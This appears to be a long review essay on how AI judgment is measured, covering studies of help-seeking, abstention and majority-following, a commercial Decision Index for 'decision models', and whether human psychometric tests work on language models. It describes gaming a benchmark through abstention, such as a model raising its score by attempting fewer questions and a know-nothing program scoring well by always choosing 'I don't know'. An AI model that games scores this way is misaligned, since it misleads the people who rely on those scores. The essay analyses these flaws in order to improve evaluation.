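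A threshold can be judged wrong only if the costs are known. In a further test, the prompt set the cost of a wrong decision at four times the cost of passing the case on. If the person who receives the case is always right, the threshold should be 1 − 1/4, or 75%. This information raised the share of correct choices by a small Qwen model from 62% to only 64%, but to 79% when the model could also reason before choosing. For GPT-5-mini, cost information and more reasoning together raised the share from 65% to 87%.

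*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that many models ask for help even when it can only lower their score. Seven openly available models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions, with 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. They could instead use an expert's answer, with a varying number of points deducted for waiting. At the highest deduction, 1.5 points, consulting the expert scored −0.5 at best, which is worse than answering wrongly without help. The models still consulted the expert 21% to 94% of the time.

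All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, as they should. But they took very little account of the stakes or the expert's accuracy. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Four models asked for help more often when it had a small cost than when it was free.

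All seven models could read the numbers, since they almost always identified the larger of two in a separate test. But they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time when the prompt gave the accuracy and penalties, compared with 83% to 100% when it gave the expected score of each action. They seem to have had trouble combining the accuracy and penalties. Another possible explanation is that models learn in training to favour correct answers over points, but a reminder to maximise the expected score didn't reliably fix their choices.

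A wider comparison covered 46 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest cost, 16 clearly asked for help more than half the time, while 18 may have asked rarely or never, so the mistake is common but not universal.

A simple program can avoid it. A study by You and colleagues took eight models' and an expert model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions and used the expected-score rule to choose between them. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than letting the models choose. The rule did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence in a particular answer, so a better way of choosing would have helped more here than better calibration.

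### Revising a view when others disagree

The expert in these experiments comes with a stated accuracy, but in real disagreements a model usually has to judge the other side's arguments. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 130 problems in medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, code review, software design and statistics, 100 of which were designed to have no single right answer.

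Each model first analyses a problem alone and states its confidence in five claims. It is then told to review its own analysis for the weakest claim, the best counterargument and any contradictions. Finally, it sees eight anonymous analyses by other models and a summary of which claims most models supported. The middle step separates changes a model makes on reflection from changes it makes because others disagree.

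The private step may mostly measure whether models follow instructions, though. In one check, five models revised 37% of their claims after a general request to review the analysis and 96% after the detailed instructions. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark tests whether models reconsider when asked, not whether they notice problems by themselves.

The overall score combines whether changes in confidence fit the strength of the disagreement, whether the model resists a wrong majority, and how well the model explains itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, at 62.2 out of 100, ahead of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.4) and GPT-5.4 (58.7).

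A second set of scores covers four abilities: monitoring, control, evaluation and self-regulation. Abtahi and colleagues describe evaluation as assessing the quality of reasoning, and control as adjusting one's strategy and resisting unjustified pressure. Their main finding is that evaluation improves with a model's size while control doesn't. But in the two model families they use to illustrate this, both scores rise together.

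| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3N (4B) | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4 (31B) | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |

How the benchmark measures these abilities helps explain why they move together. Other language models rate each response on ten qualities, and each ability score is an average of some of these ratings. Control, for example, includes how well a model handles a change of position and whether it defends a position with evidence. All ten ratings are based on the same response, so a fluent, well-organised answer can score well on every quality. A single factor explains 80% of the differences between models, which Abtahi and colleagues call a general articulation factor.

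They also report that evaluation was the weakest ability of each of the 35 models. The leaderboard doesn't fully support this either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher for evaluation (78.3) than for self-regulation (74.5). Even if evaluation did come last every time, that could be because the raters marked it more harshly.

The most informative part of the study is a follow-up that tested 11 models on 30 problems with known answers. It left the analysts' arguments unchanged but inverted the figures for how many analysts agreed. A model that followed the arguments should be largely unaffected. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash moved by 0.2 points. Mistral Small's score rose by 11.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 7.3, which suggests these models had been following the majority.

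Surprisingly, false figures improved these models' scores. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that the contradiction made the models reason for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the problems included persuasive mistakes, and the majority was often wrong. The judges rejected the majority's view on 69 of the 150 claims, so inverting the figures would often have pointed the models towards the right answer.

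Models that cited specific arguments in the main test, rather than the number of analysts who agreed, were also less affected by the inverted figures. The correlation was strong (−0.82), but 11 hand-picked models are too few to show how well this would predict other models' behaviour.

Following a majority can be good judgment. If seven advisers are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 71% of the time. The case for following it is weaker when the advisers are language models, which may share training data and make the same mistakes. In a better test, researchers would tell models how independent their advisers were and check whether the models gave the majority more weight when the advisers were more independent.

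### Experiments on people

Human test batteries measure these choices less than might be expected. The confidence component of the A-DMC, for example, requires people to mark every statement true or false, so they can't decline to answer. Other experiments let people decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites work by Koriat and Goldsmith showing that people withhold more answers as the consequences of mistakes get worse.

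Psychologists also study how people use advice. A person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final estimate. If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 120, the person has moved a third of the way toward the advice. A review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that people typically move about that far, although averaging the two estimates would be more accurate.

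The loss from holding back in this way can be small. If the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, moving a third of the way toward the other's estimate cuts the average squared error by 44%, compared with 50% for moving halfway. The bigger risk is giving the same weight to good and bad advisers. A version for language models could vary the adviser's accuracy and measure how far the model moves, which is much more informative than recording only whether it gives in.

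In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that a language model nearly always got wrong, and let some participants consult that model. Everyone could decline to answer. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

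| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people with access to AI got 9% of the questions right and had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, while people without it got 28% right and had an average confidence of 30. Money made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but those with access still declined to answer far less often than those without. At the rates in the third experiment, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

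When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, people should answer if they are more than 50% confident. In the second experiment, people who had access to AI and had money at stake were 74% confident on average, so by their own estimates they were usually right to answer. But they got only 17% of the questions right, so their confidence was far too high, even if their threshold for answering was reasonable.

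Marcoccia and colleagues argue that trusting the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know this, and relying on a tool that has usually been right before isn't obviously unreasonable. No one has tested whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. Still, people with AI got fewer answers right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" answers.

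These results suggest that testing a model alone can miss much of the harm from its wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one gives wrong answers and the other abstains. Both would score 80% for accuracy. If people reacted to the wrong answers as they did in the third experiment without money at stake, they would make about 17 mistakes on those 20 questions. If they answered as people without AI did when the second model abstained, they would make about eight.

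That comparison assumes people act the same when a model abstains as when they have no model. They might become more cautious, or look for another model that will answer. Researchers could test this by adding a group whose AI responds "I don't know" and scoring the decisions the person and the model reach together.

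## A commercial index of AI decision-making

Companies that use AI for routine decisions can compare models with commercial rankings such as the Decision Index. The index comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), which describes itself as an independent benchmarking company and sells market research to businesses. The index mainly ranks "decision models", a type of AI system that many companies released in the autumn of 2026. Most of the score depends on accuracy and calibration, although the index's name suggests a broader test of judgment.

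### What a decision model does

A decision model takes a question and a fixed list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who complains about being charged twice and wants a refund that day. The company needs to know which team should handle the message and how urgent it is. For the first question, a decision model might give the billing team 85%, the technical team 10% and the accounts team 5%. Ollama (2026) lists three kinds of question these models answer: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a score.

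The company TypeSafe released the first prominent decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) reports that about ten other companies, including OpenAI and Amazon's AWS, released similar models within weeks. Microsoft designed its version for jobs such as routing requests, sorting them by priority and checking other systems' work (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

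*Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) explains why decision models are fast. An ordinary language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, with a separate round of calculation for each one. A decision model does a single round, and software blocks every token except the labels of the allowed answers, such as A to E. The model therefore always gives an allowed answer, though it may be wrong. Without extra training, the probabilities it assigns to the labels may reflect how likely each label is to come next in a text rather than how likely it is to be right.

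"Decision" has a narrow meaning here. The company using the model writes the question, lists the options and chooses how confident the model must be before software acts on its answer.

### The six components

The table lists the six tests in the current version of the index (2.1) and the part of judgment that each comes closest to measuring.

| Component | Weight | Task | Closest part of judgment |
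|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Make five decisions about a document, such as a résumé or an invoice, and extract ten facts from it | Accuracy and calibration |
| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | 15% | Make judgements about workplace documents | Accuracy and calibration |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Answer a factual question or choose "I don't know" | Calibration and abstention |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Answer a very hard academic question or decline | Calibration and abstention |
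| When2Call | 10% | Decide whether to call a tool, ask for a missing detail or admit being unable to answer | Asking and abstention |
| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Answer several versions of the same question | Coherence |

On AA-Paperclip, a model passes a document only if all 15 of its answers, ten facts and five decisions, are right. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 2 of the index in November, the leading decision model, Drex Max v1.1, got 97% of the answers right but passed only 63% of the documents, which is the pass rate that independent mistakes would produce (0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63). It got every fact right on 88% of documents but every decision right on only 71%. If its mistakes were independent, it got each fact right about 99% of the time and each decision about 93% of the time. The decisions were therefore harder than the reading, but the AA-Paperclip score combines the two.

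AA-Omniscience-Decision adapts AA-Omniscience, a test for ordinary language models whose current version has 3,000 questions. The original test gave a point for a right answer, subtracted one for a wrong answer and gave nothing for declining to answer, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The company's main index now gives separate scores for accuracy and the rate of made-up answers on the test. The version for decision models offers a list of answers and words the "I don't know" option in ten ways, which should make it harder for a model to do well by recognising one phrase.

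### How the score treats confidence

Five of the six components use the Decision Score. If *p* is the probability a model gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, each question scores:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a customer's complaint should go to billing. If it is right, it scores 50 × (1 + 1 − 0.01) = 99.5. If it is wrong, it scores 50 × (1 + 0 − 0.81) = 9.5. Right answers score between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, so confidence changes the score only within those ranges.

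| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 92 | 32 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

Artificial Analysis chose this formula because companies usually act on a decision model's answer only when its confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person or a more capable model. The score averages the results over every threshold from 0% to 100%. The formula follows if a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer as 0, and a question passed on as the threshold itself. If a model is 90% confident, the company acts at the nine-tenths of thresholds below 90%. At the rest, it passes the question on, which scores 0.95 on average. A right answer scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, and a wrong one scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

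The average Decision Score over many questions is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), so models still do best by stating their true chance of being right. Including the Brier score can change the rankings. At launch, the model Clef passed 36% of AA-Paperclip documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed only 24%, but their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.15, so both got a Decision Score of about 55. A model that reported zero confidence in every answer would get 50, so a score of 55 is only slightly better than that and doesn't mean that a model is right 55% of the time.

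The Decision Score penalizes confident mistakes much less than Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score does. Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% lowers the score by only 8.5 points out of 100. That extra penalty is reasonable for sorting customer complaints but would be too small for a hospital.

A model can also improve its score without answering more questions correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), the new leader, Snap 1.3, improved on HLE-MultiChoice by attempting 22% of the questions instead of 50%. It gave about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from 41, but its accuracy fell from 9% to 2% over all the questions and from 18% to about 9% on those it attempted. A company that can send skipped questions to a better model would prefer the new version, because it attempts fewer questions that it would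 get wrong. Artificial Analysis labels this component "reasoning", but the higher score isn't evidence of better reasoning.

### What AA-Symmetry tests

AA-Symmetry tests whether a model's answers and probabilities stay the same when the form of a question changes. At launch, it had 120 basic questions and 440 variations, which reordered the options, swapped their labels or negated a yes-or-no question.

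A question scores 0 if the model's most probable answer changes between versions. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis converts the probability of that answer, *p*, to a scale on which chance is 0 and certainty is 1. For a question with *K* options:

probability above chance = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The score is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest of these values, and the leaderboard shows it on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a customer wants a refund, but 80% when "no" comes before "yes". When the question is whether the customer does *not* want a refund, the model gives "no" an 85% chance. With two options, these probabilities convert to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The gap is 0.2, so the question scores 80.

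This is a precise way to measure consistency, because it detects changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. It also avoids some of the random variation in chatbot tests, since a decision model outputs its probabilities directly. But the rule heavily penalizes even small changes in probability if they change the answer. A model that moves from 51% "yes" to 53% scores 96, while one that moves from 51% to 49% scores 0.

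Snap 1.3 scored 92 on the current version of AA-Symmetry. Artificial Analysis also reports that the model was consistent on 69% of questions. "Consistent" must mean something stricter here than keeping the same answer, because if the model had changed its answer on the other 31%, it could not have scored more than 69.

These variations test whether a model is consistent across formats. They would detect a preference for the first option or for the label "A", and the negated questions would detect the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in chatbots. Gain-loss framing instead changes how the outcomes are described. A model could be unaffected by the order of "operate" and "don't operate" and still choose surgery more often when it reads survival figures than when it reads mortality figures. A high AA-Symmetry score is therefore weak evidence that a model resists gain-loss framing.

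Consistency is also easy to achieve by refusing to answer. At launch, Mammoth 27B kept the same answer on 99% of the questions and scored 96, while Clef kept the same answer on 67%. According to Artificial Analysis, the top models on this test abstained often and with consistently high confidence. Only questions in which an important fact changes would expose the problem, as with the doctor who writes 50% on every case.

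### What the index leaves out

Five components, which make up 85% of the index's weight, reward accuracy and calibration. Abstention affects some of them, but the index barely tests deferral. The Decision Score assumes that a company will hand off questions below its threshold, so a model never has to decide whether an expert is reliable enough to be worth asking. A model also never sees anyone else's arguments, so it never has to decide whether to revise its view in response.

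None of the components tests forecasting, gain-loss framing or resistance to sunk costs. Perspective-taking is missing too, although a decision model may have to judge how upset a customer is. Recognising that someone is angry is only the first step, as the SimpleToM results showed. Because the options are fixed, the index also can't test whether a model can identify the options itself, an ability that Parker and Fischhoff left out of their battery too.

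Most of these gaps don't matter for a system that sends complaints to the right team, but they do if somebody treats the index as a measure of general judgment and uses it to choose a model to give advice.

### Private questions and gaming

Artificial Analysis says it revised the index to reflect real-world usefulness and to guard against gaming, in which developers tune a model to a test without making it more useful. Private data now accounts for 45% of the index's weight, up from 25%. AA-Paperclip and AA-Omniscience-Decision make up all of that 45%, so AA-Symmetry doesn't seem to count as private. The company also dropped a safety test, WildGuardTest, because models' scores were close to the maximum.

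This is part of a wider move toward private tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight "to prevent gaming" when it revised its main index of AI ability in September. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of that index with private questions or answers to 60%.

Keeping questions private stops developers from training a model on the answers, but not from training it to abstain more often. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are ambiguous or the answers wrong. Another concern is that EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA adapts a benchmark from TypeSafe, whose own model, Jev, is in the ranking. Jev wasn't among the top three models at launch, so there is little sign that this helped TypeSafe much.

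### Whether the index is valid

The launch article gives no correlations between the six components, which would help show whether they measure one ability, several or something else. Anyone could calculate these correlations from the published component scores, but with the 18 models that the leaderboard shows by default, a correlation would have to be above about 0.47 to be statistically significant.

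Even a high correlation might come from response bias, because a habit of choosing "I don't know" can affect several components. Suppose a program knows nothing, chooses "I don't know" with complete confidence whenever that is an option, and otherwise guesses and states its true chance of being right. It would average at least 50 on each of the five components that use the Decision Score. It could also score 100 on AA-Symmetry if every AA-Symmetry question had an "I don't know" option. Its overall score would then be at least 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 100 = 57.5, compared with 77 for Snap 1.3.

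Overall scores also don't show where an improvement came from. Snap 1.3 scored four points more than its predecessor, and about 3.5 of those points came from its weighted gains on AA-Symmetry (11 points before weighting) and AA-Paperclip (6 points). A company that wants a model to read invoices would learn more from the AA-Paperclip score than from the total.

The launch article offers no evidence on whether the index predicts results in use. AA-Paperclip resembles real office work, so the index could plausibly predict results for that kind of job. Artificial Analysis warns that its main index "may not apply directly to every use case", and the same caution seems reasonable for this one. Another comparison suggests that the choice of tasks matters. Bennett tested eight decision models for Arize, a company whose software uses such models, on tasks such as detecting made-up claims and choosing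 tools. The leading models were close in accuracy but differed in their sensitivity to the wording of questions. Bennett makes a case for Clef 27B, whereas a model called Clef did poorly on AA-Symmetry and cost the most to run of the decision models in the November index.

The index may also partly measure general ability. Two ordinary language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored 77 and 76 at launch, above the best decision model's 73. GPT-6 Luna cost 15 times as much as the decision model and took about 11 seconds per task instead of 0.3. To test whether the index helps predict performance beyond what general benchmarks already predict, a company could run several models on its past customer messages and count the wrong actions and unnecessary handovers.

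## Whether human tests measure the same thing in language models

The evidence that tests like the A-DMC measure decision-making competence comes from people. For example, people with high scores report fewer evictions, and scores at age 19 partly predict scores at age 30. This evidence doesn't establish what a high score means for a language model, which may score well for some other reason, such as a preference for high numbers.

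### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new tests for it instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

Part of their argument is that psychologists choose and score test questions using answers from a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, and then check that the scores predict something in that group, which doesn't include language models. A trait such as personality may not carry over to models either, because psychologists define it by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Anyone who applies the term to models first has to show that models differ in comparable ways.

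Sühr and colleagues also point out that a model can easily look human. On one personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores for each trait are between about 2.9 and 3.7. Psychologists reverse the answers to statements that describe the opposite of a trait, so that a 5 becomes a 1. If half the statements for each trait are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything averages 3. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that this model had a human-like personality.

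### What invariance requires

Measurement invariance can be explained with a standard formula for how a trait affects an answer:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Noise is everything else that affects the answer. Under the strict definition that Sühr and colleagues use, a test is invariant if people and models with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers. That requires the same intercepts, loadings and noise in both groups.

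Suppose people's answers to the A-DMC's dessert question, where 6 means stopping, follow the formula 4 + 0.6 × trait. The trait is resistance to sunk costs, and the average person's is 0. Models have been trained on many explanations of the sunk cost fallacy, so suppose their formula is 5 + 0.6 × trait. A model with a trait of 0 then answers 5, while a person with a trait of 1 answers 4.6. The model scores higher even though it is less resistant to sunk costs. But the loading, the 0.6 that multiplies the trait, is the same in both formulas, so a tester could still use the question to compare one model with another.

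A different loading causes a more serious problem. If the loading is 0.6 in people and 0.1 in models, a difference of two units in resistance to sunk costs changes a person's answer by 1.2 points but a model's by 0.2, which noise could easily hide. If the loading in models is zero, the question still produces a score, but the score does not depend on that resistance.

Sühr and colleagues estimated loadings for GPT-4 by giving it a personality questionnaire 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in GPT-4. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement (0.60²) but only 6% in GPT-4's. In GPT-4, the statement's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24.

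This comparison has a weakness, because it sets differences between people against differences between runs of a single model. Those runs may hardly differ in open-mindedness, and a trait that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in answers. Suppose the statement works equally well in both groups, but open-mindedness varies only a third as much between runs as between people. The share explained would be:

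people: 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.64) = 36%

GPT-4: (0.6 × 1/3)² / ((0.6 × 1/3)² + 0.64) = 6%

Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also had to drop 18 questionnaire items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time. Their result is a good reason not to treat repeated runs of one model like a sample of people, but researchers would need many models to find out whether a test can distinguish between them.

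### Response bias in 56 models

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models on 29 measures, treating each model as a single respondent. Five of the measures were personality traits from a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. The other 24 concerned willingness to take risks and included questionnaires and choices between gambles. The ​study compared the models' answers on these 24 with those of 1,507 people.

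Personality questionnaires can help separate traits from response bias by including both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing with it indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing indicates less. A neurotic person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas someone who just prefers high ratings will agree with both.

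For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, both would score 4.

The same idea gives a test for a whole group. If *θ* is a respondent's trait, *b* is their bias and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, then apart from noise:

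average forward-keyed answer = θ + b

average reverse-keyed answer = 2m − θ + b

The bias has the same sign in both lines and the trait has opposite signs. Across respondents, therefore:

covariance of the two averages = variance of b − variance of θ

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative, because those who agree more with one kind of item agree less with the other. If they differ mainly in bias, the covariance is positive. The table shows the corresponding correlations.

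| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Adding 1 to the correlation and dividing by 2 gives the share of these differences that comes from bias. That share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. Five models each gave the same number for all 300 items, but without them the correlations were still 0.55 to 0.74.

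Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a learned habit of agreeing with users doesn't explain the bias. Among open models, larger ones were not significantly less biased. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were about half as biased as the open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

Response bias can also make a bad test look reliable. On measures where all or nearly all items pointed the same way, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider excellent. When about half the items pointed each way, it fell to around zero or below. Across the 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with how consistent the models' answers were across items, compared with −0.41 for people. A high alpha is therefore poor evidence that a test measures a trait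 in models.

Choices between gambles did no better than questionnaires. If the risky option is "B" in one problem and "A" in the next, a model that always picks "B" looks daring in the first and cautious in the second. Bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality measures. This is worrying for decision tests because some of their problems resemble the gambles.

The evidence on gambles has two limitations. First, in one of the tasks, the position of the risky option depended on whether the payoffs were gains or losses. A model that chose the safe option for gains and the risky one for losses, as people usually do, would have seemed to prefer a position. Second, the proprietary models answered the risk measures without reasoning first, and Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options hardly affected reasoning models.

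A large share of bias means that models differ more in bias than in the trait being measured, but they may still have traits. If companies train their models to have similar personalities, even a modest bias could account for most of the remaining differences. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the models or in the tests. Many test items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume that the test-taker lives a human life.

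### Test scores and behaviour

A test could be useful if it predicted what models do, even if it were unclear what the test measured. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then set each model related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to ten American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

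Most of the models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the test items, but many were much less consistent when they reversed the order of the answer options. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers after the reversal, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The tests correlated with one another as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and models that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostility to women (−0.37). These correlations are not enough to show that the tests worked, because models that had learned to reject offensive statements would score low for both sexism and racism, however they behaved outside the tests.

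The models' test scores did not predict their behaviour. For morality, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less sexist or racist tended to behave in more sexist or racist ways. Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

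The behaviour measures also have problems. The housing task compares how prosperous the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users are, so a model that chose at random would look fair. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of 0.01, while Qwen 2.5 72B had a gap of 3.21. Larger models may be better both at rejecting racist statements and at matching neighbourhoods to stereotypes, which would produce a negative correlation.

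The scoring of the reference letters has a clearer flaw. It counts "communal" words, which people use more often about women, and the word list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman therefore scores as more communal than an otherwise identical letter about a man. If two 300-word letters each contained 15 other communal words, and one used "her" ten times where the other used "his", the odds ratio for this category would be 1.7, where 1 means no difference.

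These flaws make it harder to say what the tests measure, but the tests still don't work as a safety check. On the housing task, a low racism score didn't identify the models that treated users equally.

### Decision models as survey respondents

Some researchers use models as a cheap substitute for people in surveys. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested how well this works with 47 ordinary language models and 14 decision models, the type that the Decision Index ranks. It used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees responded to 68 statements about work. For 100 of these employees, each model received 11 details, such as age, education and job, and had to answer as that person.

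The models' answers to different statements didn't rise and fall together in the way people's did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared these patterns, called factor structures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human sample and 0.85 is the usual minimum for a fair match. The decision models scored between 0.39 and 0.79, and the median ordinary model scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.97.

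The models had trouble with reverse-keyed statements here too. People's average response to "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.86 out of 5, but Microsoft's decision model predicted an average of 3.86. The model seems to have treated most negative statements as if they were positive. Every model distinguished less sharply than people did between statements worded in opposite directions.

The decision models' probabilities were also 6% to 55% less accurate than a forecast that ignored the profiles and gave everyone the answer frequencies of 163 other employees. A statistical model fitted to those employees improved on the frequencies by only 1%, so the profiles contained very little information about individual answers. The decision models therefore had almost no chance of predicting individuals well, but they also misjudged how people answer on average.

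This audit measures how well models imitate Lithuanian office workers, not how well they make decisions, so a model could do badly on it and still give good advice. The results do count against using simulated people to validate a test, because the test's factor structure may differ between simulated and real answers. Newer models may not solve this. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release resembled the human sample less than the newest release in an earlier audit by the same researchers, though only five of the declines were larger than random variation would explain.

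### The defence of adapted tests

The main reply to these findings is that a badly adapted test can miss an ability that a model has. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) argues that a poor fit may reflect "methodological mismatch rather than construct absence".

Lin gives an example from a test of social understanding, in which someone makes a tactless remark and the test-taker has to work out whether the speaker knew it would offend. GPT-4 failed when asked "Did they know?" but succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. It had followed the story but wouldn't commit to an answer without near-certainty. LLaMA2-70B passed the standard test but couldn't recognise stories in which the speaker did know. Scores on the original question therefore understated GPT-4's social understanding and overstated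 LLaMA2-70B's.

Lin would redefine human traits before testing models for them. Conscientiousness in people involves effort and self-discipline, which a model may not have. A tester could instead measure how carefully a model follows instructions and organises its answers. Lin would call this a "response-organization tendency" and reserve "conscientiousness" for cases where researchers had shown that the measurements were equivalent. Ye and colleagues similarly use constructs to describe systematic patterns in a model's responses, without making claims about its inner life.

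This answers much of the objection about the robot's pulse, because the tester no longer claims to measure the human trait. But the tester also can't use evidence from people, such as the link between A-DMC scores and evictions, to show what a redefined score means in a model. Sühr and colleagues agree with Lin that researchers should validate tests on models, and the two differ mainly over whether to start from human tests. Designing new tests still leaves the hardest problem, which is deciding what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled this, given that thousands of public models derive from a few originals.

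How much evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Lin doesn't require invariance for describing a single model, such as by reporting that it carried on with the failing project in three of ten problems, which is a fact about its answers. Comparing a trait between models may require invariance, and comparing models' average scores with people's always does. Equal loadings aren't enough for comparing averages because, as the dessert example showed, different intercepts can make the group with less of the trait score higher.

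Changing how a human test is administered doesn't establish that it measures the same thing in models as in people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes giving human tests to models repeatedly in Chinese and English, with instructions that include an "AI self-mapping rule", presumably for questions that assume a human life. Repeating a test can reveal unstable answers, but not a consistent bias toward high numbers, which would produce stable answers.

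Another defence is that tasks with right answers differ from self-descriptions. A model that finds the DVD player with the highest average score has done the task, not just rated itself as careful. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* illustrates the difference. Models rated their own intellectual humility far higher than human experts did, but neither group was significantly susceptible to two common biases when researchers tested for them directly.

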